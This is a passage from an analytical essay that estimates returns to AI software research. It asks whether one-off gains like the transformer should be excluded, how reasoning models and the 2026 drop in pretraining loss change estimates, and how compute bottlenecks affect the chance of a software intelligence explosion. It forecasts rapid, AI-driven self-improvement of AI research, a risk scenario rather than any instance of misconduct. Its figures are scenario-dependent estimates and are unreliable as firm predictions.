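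|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| Chinchilla correction | 910-fold | 1.9-fold | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Transformer | 9.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Both | 2.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The growth rate of 1.15 is for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when it was growing unusually fast. Research input probably grew more slowly over the longer period, so the last column uses 0.6, the growth rate implied by counts of published papers. The choice of growth rate determines whether r starts above or below 1, but removing the transformer's gain lowers r by 72% in both cases. For Stockfish, removing the neural network's initial gain lowered the growth ratio by about 12%.

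The size of a scale-dependent gain also varies with the scale at which it is measured, so the estimate depends on which value is removed. The table excludes the transformer's gain at its 2023 value of 352-fold. Removing its 2017 value of 77-fold instead would leave an r of 0.30 rather than 0.18 with the faster input growth. The gain increased between those years because training runs grew. Most of the credit for that increase belongs to the people who paid for the computation, so counting it as a return to research is hard to justify.

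Fixing the amount of computation avoids this problem but gives a different r for each amount. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress at perhaps 20-fold, which gives an r of 0.24 with input growth of 1.15. At 10^18, Forethought, citing an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, reports a 155-fold gain, compared with 21,400-fold for models that followed the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, fixing the computation removes half of the progress, and the transformer still accounts for nearly all of what remains.

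The choice of baseline can determine whether a study finds any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer, because the calculation assumes that the mixture-of-experts design doubles efficiency by the same factor every year. With input growth of 1.15, r is 0.42 if the baseline is the LSTM and zero if it is the ordinary transformer.

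### Reasoning models

The transformer is an old gain that may never be matched in size, so including it could make r too high for forecasting. Reasoning models are so recent that most efficiency series barely include them. If they began a new trend, the long-run average is too low.

Pretraining loss misses them altogether. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 recipe, now chief science officer at Anthropic.) His post compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 listed the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

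| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining and came out before o3, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

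These points can be roughly converted into efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute (6.5 points per natural-log unit). If Anthropic's version uses the same scale, the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 correspond to an 11-fold increase in effective compute, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to about a 30-fold increase. The o1 figure is close to the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models from individual benchmarks.

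A jump of this size changes r a great deal when the record is short. The earlier calculation for OpenAI, which covered about three years and counted only progress in pretraining, gave an r of 0.95. One extra tenfold gain in those three years adds ln 10 / (3 × 1.15), or 0.67, and brings r to 1.6. A 30-fold gain brings it to 1.9. Both figures are too high because they attribute the whole improvement to software, when some of it came from the computation used for reinforcement learning. The size of the error is unknown because the companies don't publish how much computation they used.

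It is still unclear whether this was one jump or the start of a trend, but scores kept rising after the first reasoning models. The move from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. IT之家 reports scores of 130, 133 and 140 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses were nearly identical. A discovery that developers could apply only once would not produce these repeated gains.

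Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration at around the time reasoning models arrived. It can't be attributed to a single cause, because within the same few months developers gave models more computation for answering questions, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, a coding benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Part of the acceleration may therefore be specific to the tasks that labs train for, and an r based on those tasks would overstate general progress.

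### The faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The losses are given as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each next piece of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results about 0.76. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

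*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not imply a sevenfold faster gain in efficiency, because loss also falls when a company spends more on training, and OpenAI's loss figures do not come with the training compute of each model. The conversion also depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. As an illustration, suppose the exponent of 0.093 from the small transformer experiments applied here. The fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would then equal a 6.5-fold increase in effective compute if the lowest possible loss were zero, and a 114-fold increase if it were 0.5.

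The shape of the curve could be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports that Toby Ord has this concern, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text, which came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the break in the curve. A change made in 2024 would not by itself explain a break in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same method of splitting text. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6, so at least one other company has reached losses in the new range.

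OpenAI attributes the gain mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw argues more specifically that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, the company could apply the ideas it had accumulated and use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. The loss data fit this explanation, since they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

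If gw is right, the break in the trend is mainly a matter of timing. Suppose loss fell by 0.022 a year for three and a half years and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, for nine months. The average for the whole period is 0.046 a year, only about twice the old rate. An estimate of r based only on 2026 would attribute to nine months of research results that took much longer to produce. If the estimate used only the years up to 2025, it would include the research but leave out its results.

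Evidence from Anthropic suggests that automation plays a larger role. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated the company and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Larger training runs are a less likely explanation at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less.

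If AI is doing more of the research, research input is also growing faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. An estimate of r that includes the recent jump in output should also count the agents' labour as input.

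The adjustment could be large. Suppose efficiency is now growing tenfold a year, and AI research labour has 5% of the weight in the input measure and grows at 9.2 a year, as in the earlier example. Then r falls from 2.0 to 1.5. With a weight of 15%, r would be 0.98.

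## Whether one-off gains should be excluded

Removing the transformer from the record of language-model progress lowers r by 72%, so a forecaster needs a good reason either to remove it or to leave it in. Calling the gain an outlier isn't enough to decide, because "outlier" can mean a measurement error, a gain that cannot recur, a rare draw from a process that will produce more such gains, or the start of a new trend, and each should be treated differently.

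### Four meanings of "outlier"

Measurement errors are the easiest to deal with, because nobody argues for keeping a gain that didn't happen. Anson Ho of Epoch AI mentions one comparison of models in which the training compute needed for a fixed capability appeared to fall 30,000-fold in a year. Ho treats such figures as dubious and relies on the median of many comparisons. Checking a second benchmark or method will often reveal an error, because a real gain should show up there too.

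The claim that a gain cannot recur has to mean that no other discovery of similar size remains, since no discovery of any size can be made twice. This is only easy to show when there is a known limit. For example, once developers divide computation between model size and training text in the best proportion, they cannot gain anything more by changing the proportion. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels are 50% efficient, improving them can at most double their efficiency. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for network architectures such as the transformer.

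If the gain was a rare draw, similar gains should appear in longer records or in related fields. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from labs with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. They want to know which input limits progress, but the answer would also help show whether large gains are likely to recur. If a few people keep producing large gains, they will probably produce more for as long as they keep working.

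Later data can help show whether an exceptional year was a one-off gain or the start of a new trend. If exceptional years occur at random about once a decade, there is only a 10% chance that the year after one will also be exceptional. Two in a row would therefore be fairly good evidence of a new trend, and the continued rise in scores after the first reasoning model is evidence of this kind. But forecasters usually need a value for r before the later data arrive.

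One gain can also fit two of these descriptions. The invention of the transformer may have been a rare draw, but the transformer's advantage then grew because training runs got larger, and it would stop growing if training runs did.

### A ten-year example

Suppose a field's research input doubles every year for ten years. Efficiency doubles once in each of nine years and six times in the other year, so it grows 64-fold in that year. The last column of the table shows what each value of r would imply if AI did all the research on fixed hardware, with λ = 1.

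| Treatment | Doublings of efficiency | Doublings of input | r | Time per doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Cap the gain at two doublings | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | 94% |
| Drop the whole year | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Drop the gain but keep that year's input | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 108% |

The same ten years can therefore imply accelerating, steady or slowing progress.

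An r of 1.5 is the field's actual return on its research over the decade. It is also the right average for a long forecast if a similar one-off gain occurs for every ten doublings of input.

Dropping the whole year that contains the one-off gain gives the return in an ordinary year. This is a sensible value for forecasting the next twelve months, since nine years out of ten were ordinary.

If only the gain is excluded, the estimate still counts the research done in the exceptional year but treats it as having produced nothing. The resulting estimate, 0.9, is appropriate for a future in which labs keep paying people to look for major discoveries but there are none left to find.

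A cap makes sense for someone who expects more large gains, but smaller than this one, or who believes that something important happened but doubts its measured size. The cap of two doublings is arbitrary, and each further doubling allowed would add 0.1 to r. Winsorizing, a common form of capping, sets the cap at the largest value among the remaining years. Here that is one doubling, so r would be 1.0.

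### The case for exclusion

A commenter in *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum discussion of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, briefly argued for exclusion. The commenter noted that apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, no software improvement in the study had been very large, and suggested that without those two, the record might show that returns were already diminishing. Software progress on fixed hardware would then be more of a "damp squib" than an explosion. The commenter claimed no expertise and wanted specialists to redo the analysis.

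The argument for excluding one-off gains depends on three premises: that gains of this size will not recur, that the rest of the record represents the future, and that an analyst can separate the effort behind the large gains from all other effort.

Another commenter rejected the premise about recurrence, replying that if two changes supplied most of the progress, no one knows what a third would do. That reply has statistical support, because one event is weak evidence of how often such events occur. A single exceptional year in a decade is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per decade. In the ten-year example, each exceptional year adds five doublings beyond the ordinary one, so the long-run r could be anywhere from 1.01 to 3.8, and excluding the gain amounts to choosing the bottom of that range.

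A better argument for the premise applies if computing power stops growing. Ho thinks innovations that greatly improve models without more training compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. Ho also notes that training a model as small as GPT-2 on human feedback or for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste. Some large gains may therefore become available only when training runs reach a certain size. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r come from a period of rapid growth in computing power, and conclude that these estimates are too high for a period in which computing power is fixed or grows slowly.

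This is a good reason to count the transformer's gain at its 2017 size instead of its 2023 size, but not a good reason to exclude it.

The premise that the remaining years represent the future is questionable because progress in those years may have depended on the breakthrough. If the breakthrough came in the fifth year, and half of the progress in the next five years consisted of refinements to it, excluding it consistently would mean removing those 2.5 doublings as well. That would leave 6.5 doublings of efficiency for ten doublings of input, giving an r of 0.65.

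The Jones model gives a rough check on this. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to I/A, so five extra doublings of efficiency should cut the later growth rate to 1/32 of what it would otherwise have been. In the example, however, efficiency goes straight back to doubling every year. Either rising efficiency barely slows further progress, or the breakthrough made new improvements possible. In the second case, an estimate that deletes the breakthrough but keeps the later years fails to count those improvements as part of the breakthrough's effect.

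Excluding a large gain because it has been used up also risks double counting. Small discoveries get used up too, and the Jones model already includes this through β. Estimating β from the remaining gains may therefore lower the forecast of future progress twice for the same exhausted idea.

The effort behind a large gain is hard to separate from other research effort because most of it probably went into ideas that failed. Before the transformer, many researchers tried to improve on recurrent networks in other ways. Their work remains in the input series even if the transformer is excluded from the output series. Dropping the year of the breakthrough removes only that year's growth in input, but the search may have taken many years, and the people hired that year stayed on afterwards.

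This problem is limited because r depends on how fast input grows, not on its level. If a constant tenth of the field had worked on major new designs, removing those people would leave the remaining input doubling every year as before. Removing them changes r only if their share of the field changed. If their share rose from 10% to 50% over the decade, input to ordinary work would have grown 569-fold instead of 1,024-fold, or 9.2 doublings instead of 10. With nine doublings of efficiency from ordinary work, r would be 0.98 instead of 0.9.

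### What trimming does to the average

People usually consider excluding a year with a 64-fold gain, but not one in which a hundred researchers found nothing. Removing only the large successes biases the estimate of r downward.

Trimming both ends equally doesn't solve this when the gains are lopsided. In the ten-year example, removing the best year and one of the worst leaves eight years with one doubling each, so r is 1.0. Using the median year also gives 1.0. Statisticians call such methods robust because a few extreme values hardly affect them. They describe a typical year well, but a forecast depends on the total. Over another ten doublings of input, efficiency would grow 1,024-fold if r is 1.0 and 32,768-fold if r is 1.5. Similarly, an insurer that left hurricane years out of its records would estimate claims in a typical year accurately but set its premiums too low.

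More data would not remove the bias in the robust methods. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of six doublings and a 90% chance of one. The true long-run r is then 1.5, but the median will settle at 1.0 however long the record gets. The plain average is unbiased but very noisy over ten years. About 35% of ten-year records would contain no exceptional year and give an r of 1.0, 39% would contain one and give 1.5, and 26% would contain more than one and give 2.0 or more.

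One good reason to discount a large gain is that forecasters tend to study fields that have already succeeded. If they looked only at ten-year records with at least one exceptional year, the average r in this example would be about 1.77, while the true value is 1.5. Language models probably attract so much attention partly because the transformer worked. This selection effect justifies lowering the estimate somewhat, but by much less than excluding the gain entirely would lower it.

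### Whether innovation is heavy-tailed

Whether large gains will recur depends on how the sizes of discoveries are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) presents a theory of growth in which the distribution of discovery sizes determines the returns to research.

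In Kortum's theory, each research attempt produces a technique of random efficiency, and people use the best one found so far. Suppose the chance that a technique's efficiency exceeds x is x^(−k), which is a heavy-tailed distribution called a Pareto. The best efficiency found in N attempts is then roughly proportional to N^(1/k). Each doubling of cumulative research therefore brings, on average, 1/k doublings of efficiency, so r = 1/k.

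The same k determines how large the improvements are. When an attempt beats the current best, the chance that it does so by more than a factor of J is

J^(−k) = J^(−1/r)

If r is 1, half of all new records at least double efficiency, and one in 64 brings six doublings or more. The share that brings six doublings or more rises to one in 16 if r is 1.5 and falls to one in 4,096 if r is 0.5. In this theory, researchers can't exclude the large gains and estimate r from the rest, because a high r and frequent large gains both come from the same heavy tail.

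A large gain is evidence about r, because large gains are more likely when r is higher. After N attempts, the next one has roughly a 1/N chance of being the best so far, so a single search should produce about seven records over ten doublings of research. The chance that at least one of those records is a gain of six doublings is 35% if r is 1.5 and 10% if r is 1.

A single search would produce no gain in about half of all years, so the nine steady years in the example don't look like the result of one. Real software research is closer to many searches running at once, one for each component. Their combined gains are fairly smooth unless one component affects everything else, as a network's architecture does.

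If the tail is thinner, so that the chance of exceeding x falls exponentially, the best of N attempts grows only as fast as the logarithm of N. Doubling the research then adds about 10% to efficiency after a thousand attempts and 5% after a million, so r keeps falling. A forecaster who believes the large gains are over is in effect predicting this kind of decline.

Evidence from other technologies suggests that very large jumps happen but are uncommon. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported on 37 technological trends. Ten events each clearly brought more progress than another century at the earlier rate would have. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight. But the group looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its sample exaggerates how common they are.

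The evidence from software is mixed. Stockfish's gains roughly followed a bell curve until it adopted a neural network, and volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun progressed in dozens of small steps. For language models, one change of architecture accounts for most of the measured gain. Gains may be small while people refine a fixed design and large when they replace it, but three records are too few to establish that. Erdil and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using heavy-tailed distributions, which is that under certain conditions the sum of many heavy-tailed steps is itself heavy-tailed, so jumps don't average out.

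### Growth spurts

Sometimes a whole period is exceptional, and not just one discovery. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". In their example, a program needs two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI helps improve only the efficiency of the second process, A2. If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency A is 0.5. Doubling A2 raises A by 33%, the next doubling raises it by 20%, and the one after that by 11%. Even if the second process required no resources, A would only reach 1, because the first process would still require as many as before.

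Suppose that each doubling of A2 takes one doubling of research. Then r for overall efficiency would be 0.42 for the first doubling, 0.26 for the second and 0.15 for the third. By the third doubling, an estimate made early in the spurt would be almost three times the actual value. No single step looks like an outlier, so a rule that removes outliers would leave the spurt in the data.

Spurts are easier to predict than discoveries because engineers can often tell what share of the total resources a process uses and how close it is to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI's help. They expect the largest benefits where results take few resources to check, as when making a finished model run faster. Checking a new architecture takes much more. If they are right, AI may at first speed up refinements more than the search for another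 discovery like the transformer.

### What forecasters have done

The main published estimates of r for software keep every genuine gain. Erdil and colleagues kept the neural network's gain in the Stockfish record, and Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates, so they could not remove individual gains. Chan and colleagues use the existing estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate, without correcting for the growth in computing power.

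*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a similar approach. It sets r at 1.25, based on Erdil and colleagues' results for several fields, including computer chess. With λ at 0.4, this implies a β of 0.32. It also allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. If that means a tenfold range centred on 0.32, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4. This range is much wider than the 0.9 to 1.5 in the ten-year example, but it covers every source of error at once, so it doesn't show how much any one gain matters.

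Some forecasters have lowered their estimate of the whole rate of progress instead of excluding a particular gain. Ho reports that Ajeya Cotra, in an earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, lowered the estimate of software progress partly because developers aim their work at the benchmarks used to measure it. Davidson used a similar argument. This correction lowers the estimates for ordinary and exceptional years alike, which makes sense if the problem is the benchmark.

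Ho thinks that many estimates of r use too low a rate of software progress, and that correcting this would raise them several-fold. But Ho also thinks that the estimates are inflated by counting gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. Ho weighs these two errors by judgement, and considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

### Alternatives to keeping or dropping a gain

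The simplest improvement is to publish r with and without the gain, and to give the gain's size, its date and the amount of computation at which it was measured. Readers who disagree about whether such a gain will recur can then choose which estimate to use. Two estimates are also harder to misread than a single one produced by dropping data without saying so.

Leave-one-out checks extend this to every year. In the ten-year example, leaving out any ordinary year gives an r of 1.56, while leaving out the exceptional year gives 1.0. These ten results give a standard error of 0.5, so the estimate would be 1.5 ± 0.5. Even this range may be too narrow, because ten years with only one large gain provide little evidence of how large the next could be. The check also requires yearly data, which most fields of AI lack.

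Analysts can also vary the window. If the gain came in the fifth year, every five-year window that includes that year gives an r of 2.0, and the only one that doesn't gives 1.0. Three-year windows give 2.7 with the gain and 1.0 without it. An estimate that changes this much with the starting date mainly reflects whether the window contains the gain. This is a particular concern for estimates based on the few years since ChatGPT, or on the months since pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026.

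Where there is enough data, the best option is to model jumps explicitly, as Erdil and colleagues did with their stable distribution. A simpler version is

r = r₀ + pJ

where r₀ is the return from ordinary work, p is the number of large gains per doubling of input, and J is the number of extra doublings that each one brings. In the ten-year example, r₀ is 1.0, p is 0.1 and J is 5, which gives 1.5. A forecaster who thinks future jumps will be half as large can set J to 2.5 and get 1.25. Someone who thinks they are over can set p to zero. The disagreement is then about p and J, which people can investigate, and not about whether to delete a data point.

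Keeping the jumps separate also changes the forecast. With an r of 1.5, the next five doublings of input would produce 7.5 doublings of efficiency, or a 181-fold gain. But if p = 0.1 means a 10% chance of a large gain with each doubling of input, the result after five doublings is never 181-fold. If no large gain occurs (a 59% chance), efficiency rises 32-fold, and if at least one does (a 41% chance), it rises 1,024-fold or more.

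## From historical returns to returns in an automated lab

Regardless of how a forecaster treats one-off gains, the estimate of r comes from a period when AI companies were adding both staff and computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply more and more research labour while the stock of chips stayed the same. The AI researchers might also be better at the work than the people they replaced. Forecasters therefore adjust the historical r before using it, and some adjustments change it by a factor of two or three.

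### Returns with compute held fixed

The simplest way to separate the two inputs is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to combine labour and capital. Here it combines research labour, L, with experimental compute, E:

I = L^w E^(1−w)

The exponent w is labour's weight, the same weight as in the earlier formula for the growth of research input.

Suppose that AI does all of the research, so that L is proportional to efficiency, A, while E stays constant. Research input is then proportional to A^w, and the Jones equation becomes

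(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(λw − β)

With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λw is larger than β, or equivalently if wr is larger than 1. Fixing compute therefore multiplies r by labour's weight, w. The product wr is the labour-only return, the number of times efficiency doubles when research labour doubles and compute stays the same.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, which divides their estimates of r by three and brings every central estimate below 1. The highest, for language models, falls from 1.9 to 0.63, and the OpenAI estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.32. Only the top of the 90% interval for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

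The discount would also make progress slow down faster. If λ = 1 and r = 0.95, the discount makes each doubling of efficiency take 65% longer than the last, rather than 4% longer.

An r calculated from staff numbers alone needs an even larger discount if compute grew faster than staff. For OpenAI, the staff-only r was 1.3. With a labour weight of one third, the labour-only return is still 0.32, so the correct discount is about three quarters instead of two thirds.

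### How much weight labour should have

Ho and Whitfill took their weights from OpenAI's spending, which puts labour's weight between 0.25 and 0.41. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose 0.5 for labour in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

Another approach is to ask researchers how much they would slow down with less compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by a factor of about 2.5. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. Davidson and Houlden report that the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, expected the same cut to slow them by only 40%, which would give labour a weight of 0.78. Both conversions assume λ = 1.

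The table applies these weights to OpenAI's growth rates, 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for compute.

| Source of the weight | Labour's weight | Labour-only return if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If it grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending, broad definition | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI's spending, central value | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI's spending, narrow definition | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
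| Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.07 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| Interviews for *AI 2027* | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.89 |

At the threefold rate, no labour weight in the table is high enough for an explosion. At the tenfold rate, which includes post-training, a weight above roughly 0.47 is enough.

Neither kind of evidence is very good. Spending shares equal the weights only if labs can buy as much of each input as they want. If good researchers are scarce, a lab may spend heavily on compute because it can't hire fast enough, and labour's share of spending would then be lower than its weight. The interviews avoid this problem, but the people interviewed had to imagine working under conditions that few of them had experienced.

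### When labour is a poor substitute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. A more general function drops this assumption:

I = [w L^ρ + (1−w) E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. Above 1, the inputs are good substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

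If the inputs are complements, unlimited labour cannot raise research input above a ceiling set by compute. Starting from L = E = 1, the ceiling is (1−w)^(1/ρ) times the current level, where 1−w is the weight on compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, and finds that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The formula gives 32 if the weights are equal, but 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds.

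Even if progress reached 30 times the current pace, it would slow down once research input reached its ceiling, because improvements would keep getting harder to find.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, gives the condition for an explosion in each case, here in terms of r and β:

- If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the model without compute.
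- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1.
- If it is below 1, β must be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

These conditions describe the long run and can be misleading about the next few years. For a forecast, the height of the ceiling on research input matters more than whether there is one. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.99, for example, the third condition rules out an explosion, but the ceiling is about 10^30 times the current level of research input. Software would probably reach physical limits long before research input reached that ceiling.

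### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to changing prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company gets as much research as possible for its money, then

log(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × log(wage / price of compute)

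For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using a hundred times as much per employee, the elasticity is 2. If they don't change the amount per employee, it is zero.

The first version of the regression gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and the historical r needs no discount.

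The second version assumes that small experiments become less useful as the best models get larger. It replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

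The two versions give different results because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of an experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages as models grew. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. In the first version, that share grew as compute got cheaper, which happens when buyers can use it to replace something else. The second version has the share growing even as experiments got more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

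The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, the quantity of interest. The regression also controls for training compute, so all the information about the elasticity comes from how headcount moved with prices. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

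The first version uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out a sign that its equation is wrong. Adding training compute to the regression changed the result, which should not have happened if the equation were right. They ran robustness checks on both versions, and the two still disagreed.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The discounts so far assume that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this assumption is too pessimistic, because better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A lab that halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality can train twice as many such models on the same chips.

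If efficiency gains apply equally to running AI researchers and running experiments, doubling A doubles both inputs, so research input also doubles, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The compute discount then disappears, and the condition for an explosion is r > 1 again.

The gains may apply only partly to experiments. If each doubling of A cuts the compute an experiment needs by a factor of 2^e, the Cobb-Douglas discount changes from w to w + (1−w)e. With a labour weight of one third and e = 0.5, r is multiplied by two thirds instead of one third. The estimate for language models would then fall from 1.9 to 1.3, which is still above the threshold, and OpenAI's would fall from 0.95 to 0.64.

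This reply is weaker if experiments have to be close to the frontier. A more efficient algorithm lets a lab train a better model with the same compute, but researchers must then test their next ideas on that better model. This is why the gain cancels out in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. A lab could avoid the problem for a while by keeping its models at the same level and using the savings for more experiments, but it would have to postpone making its AI researchers smarter.

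The frontier argument also changes how to interpret the historical data, in a way that makes an explosion look more likely. Davidson and Houlden note that larger compute budgets haven't let labs run more experiments at the scale of their best models, because those models grew too. If only such experiments count, the compute input to research was already constant in the historical data, and dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives the labour-only return. For OpenAI this return is 1.3, four times the value if all compute is treated as useful for experiments.

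### Smarter researchers and gains after pretraining

A gain in training efficiency can give an automated lab better AI researchers as well as more of them. To measure both effects on one scale, Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency produces about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of differences in productivity between people suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2, which doubles r.

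Including gains made after pretraining raises the estimate of r further, since estimates for computer vision and the usual estimates for language models leave them out. Eth and Davidson argue that new abilities have added more to the usefulness of recent AI than cheaper versions of old abilities. Their example is training on human feedback, which turned models that imitated internet text into assistants. The size of the adjustment is hard to estimate because nobody knows how long such gains can continue without a better base model.

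Tadepalli objects to treating more researchers as a substitute for better ones. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as many tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do. More efficient AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI can do more of the tasks. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and whichever improves more slowly limits progress.

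Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the return on efficiency and 3.45 for the return on capability. The second figure means capability is improving much faster than the threshold requires, though its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Speeding up capability gains further would therefore not help much, because efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. This contradicts Davidson and Houlden's adjustment, in which smarter AI doubles r. Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, so neither figure is discounted for it.

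### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from an r of about 1.4, based on Epoch AI's study of computer vision, and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Change | Value after it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers smarter | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Gains after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
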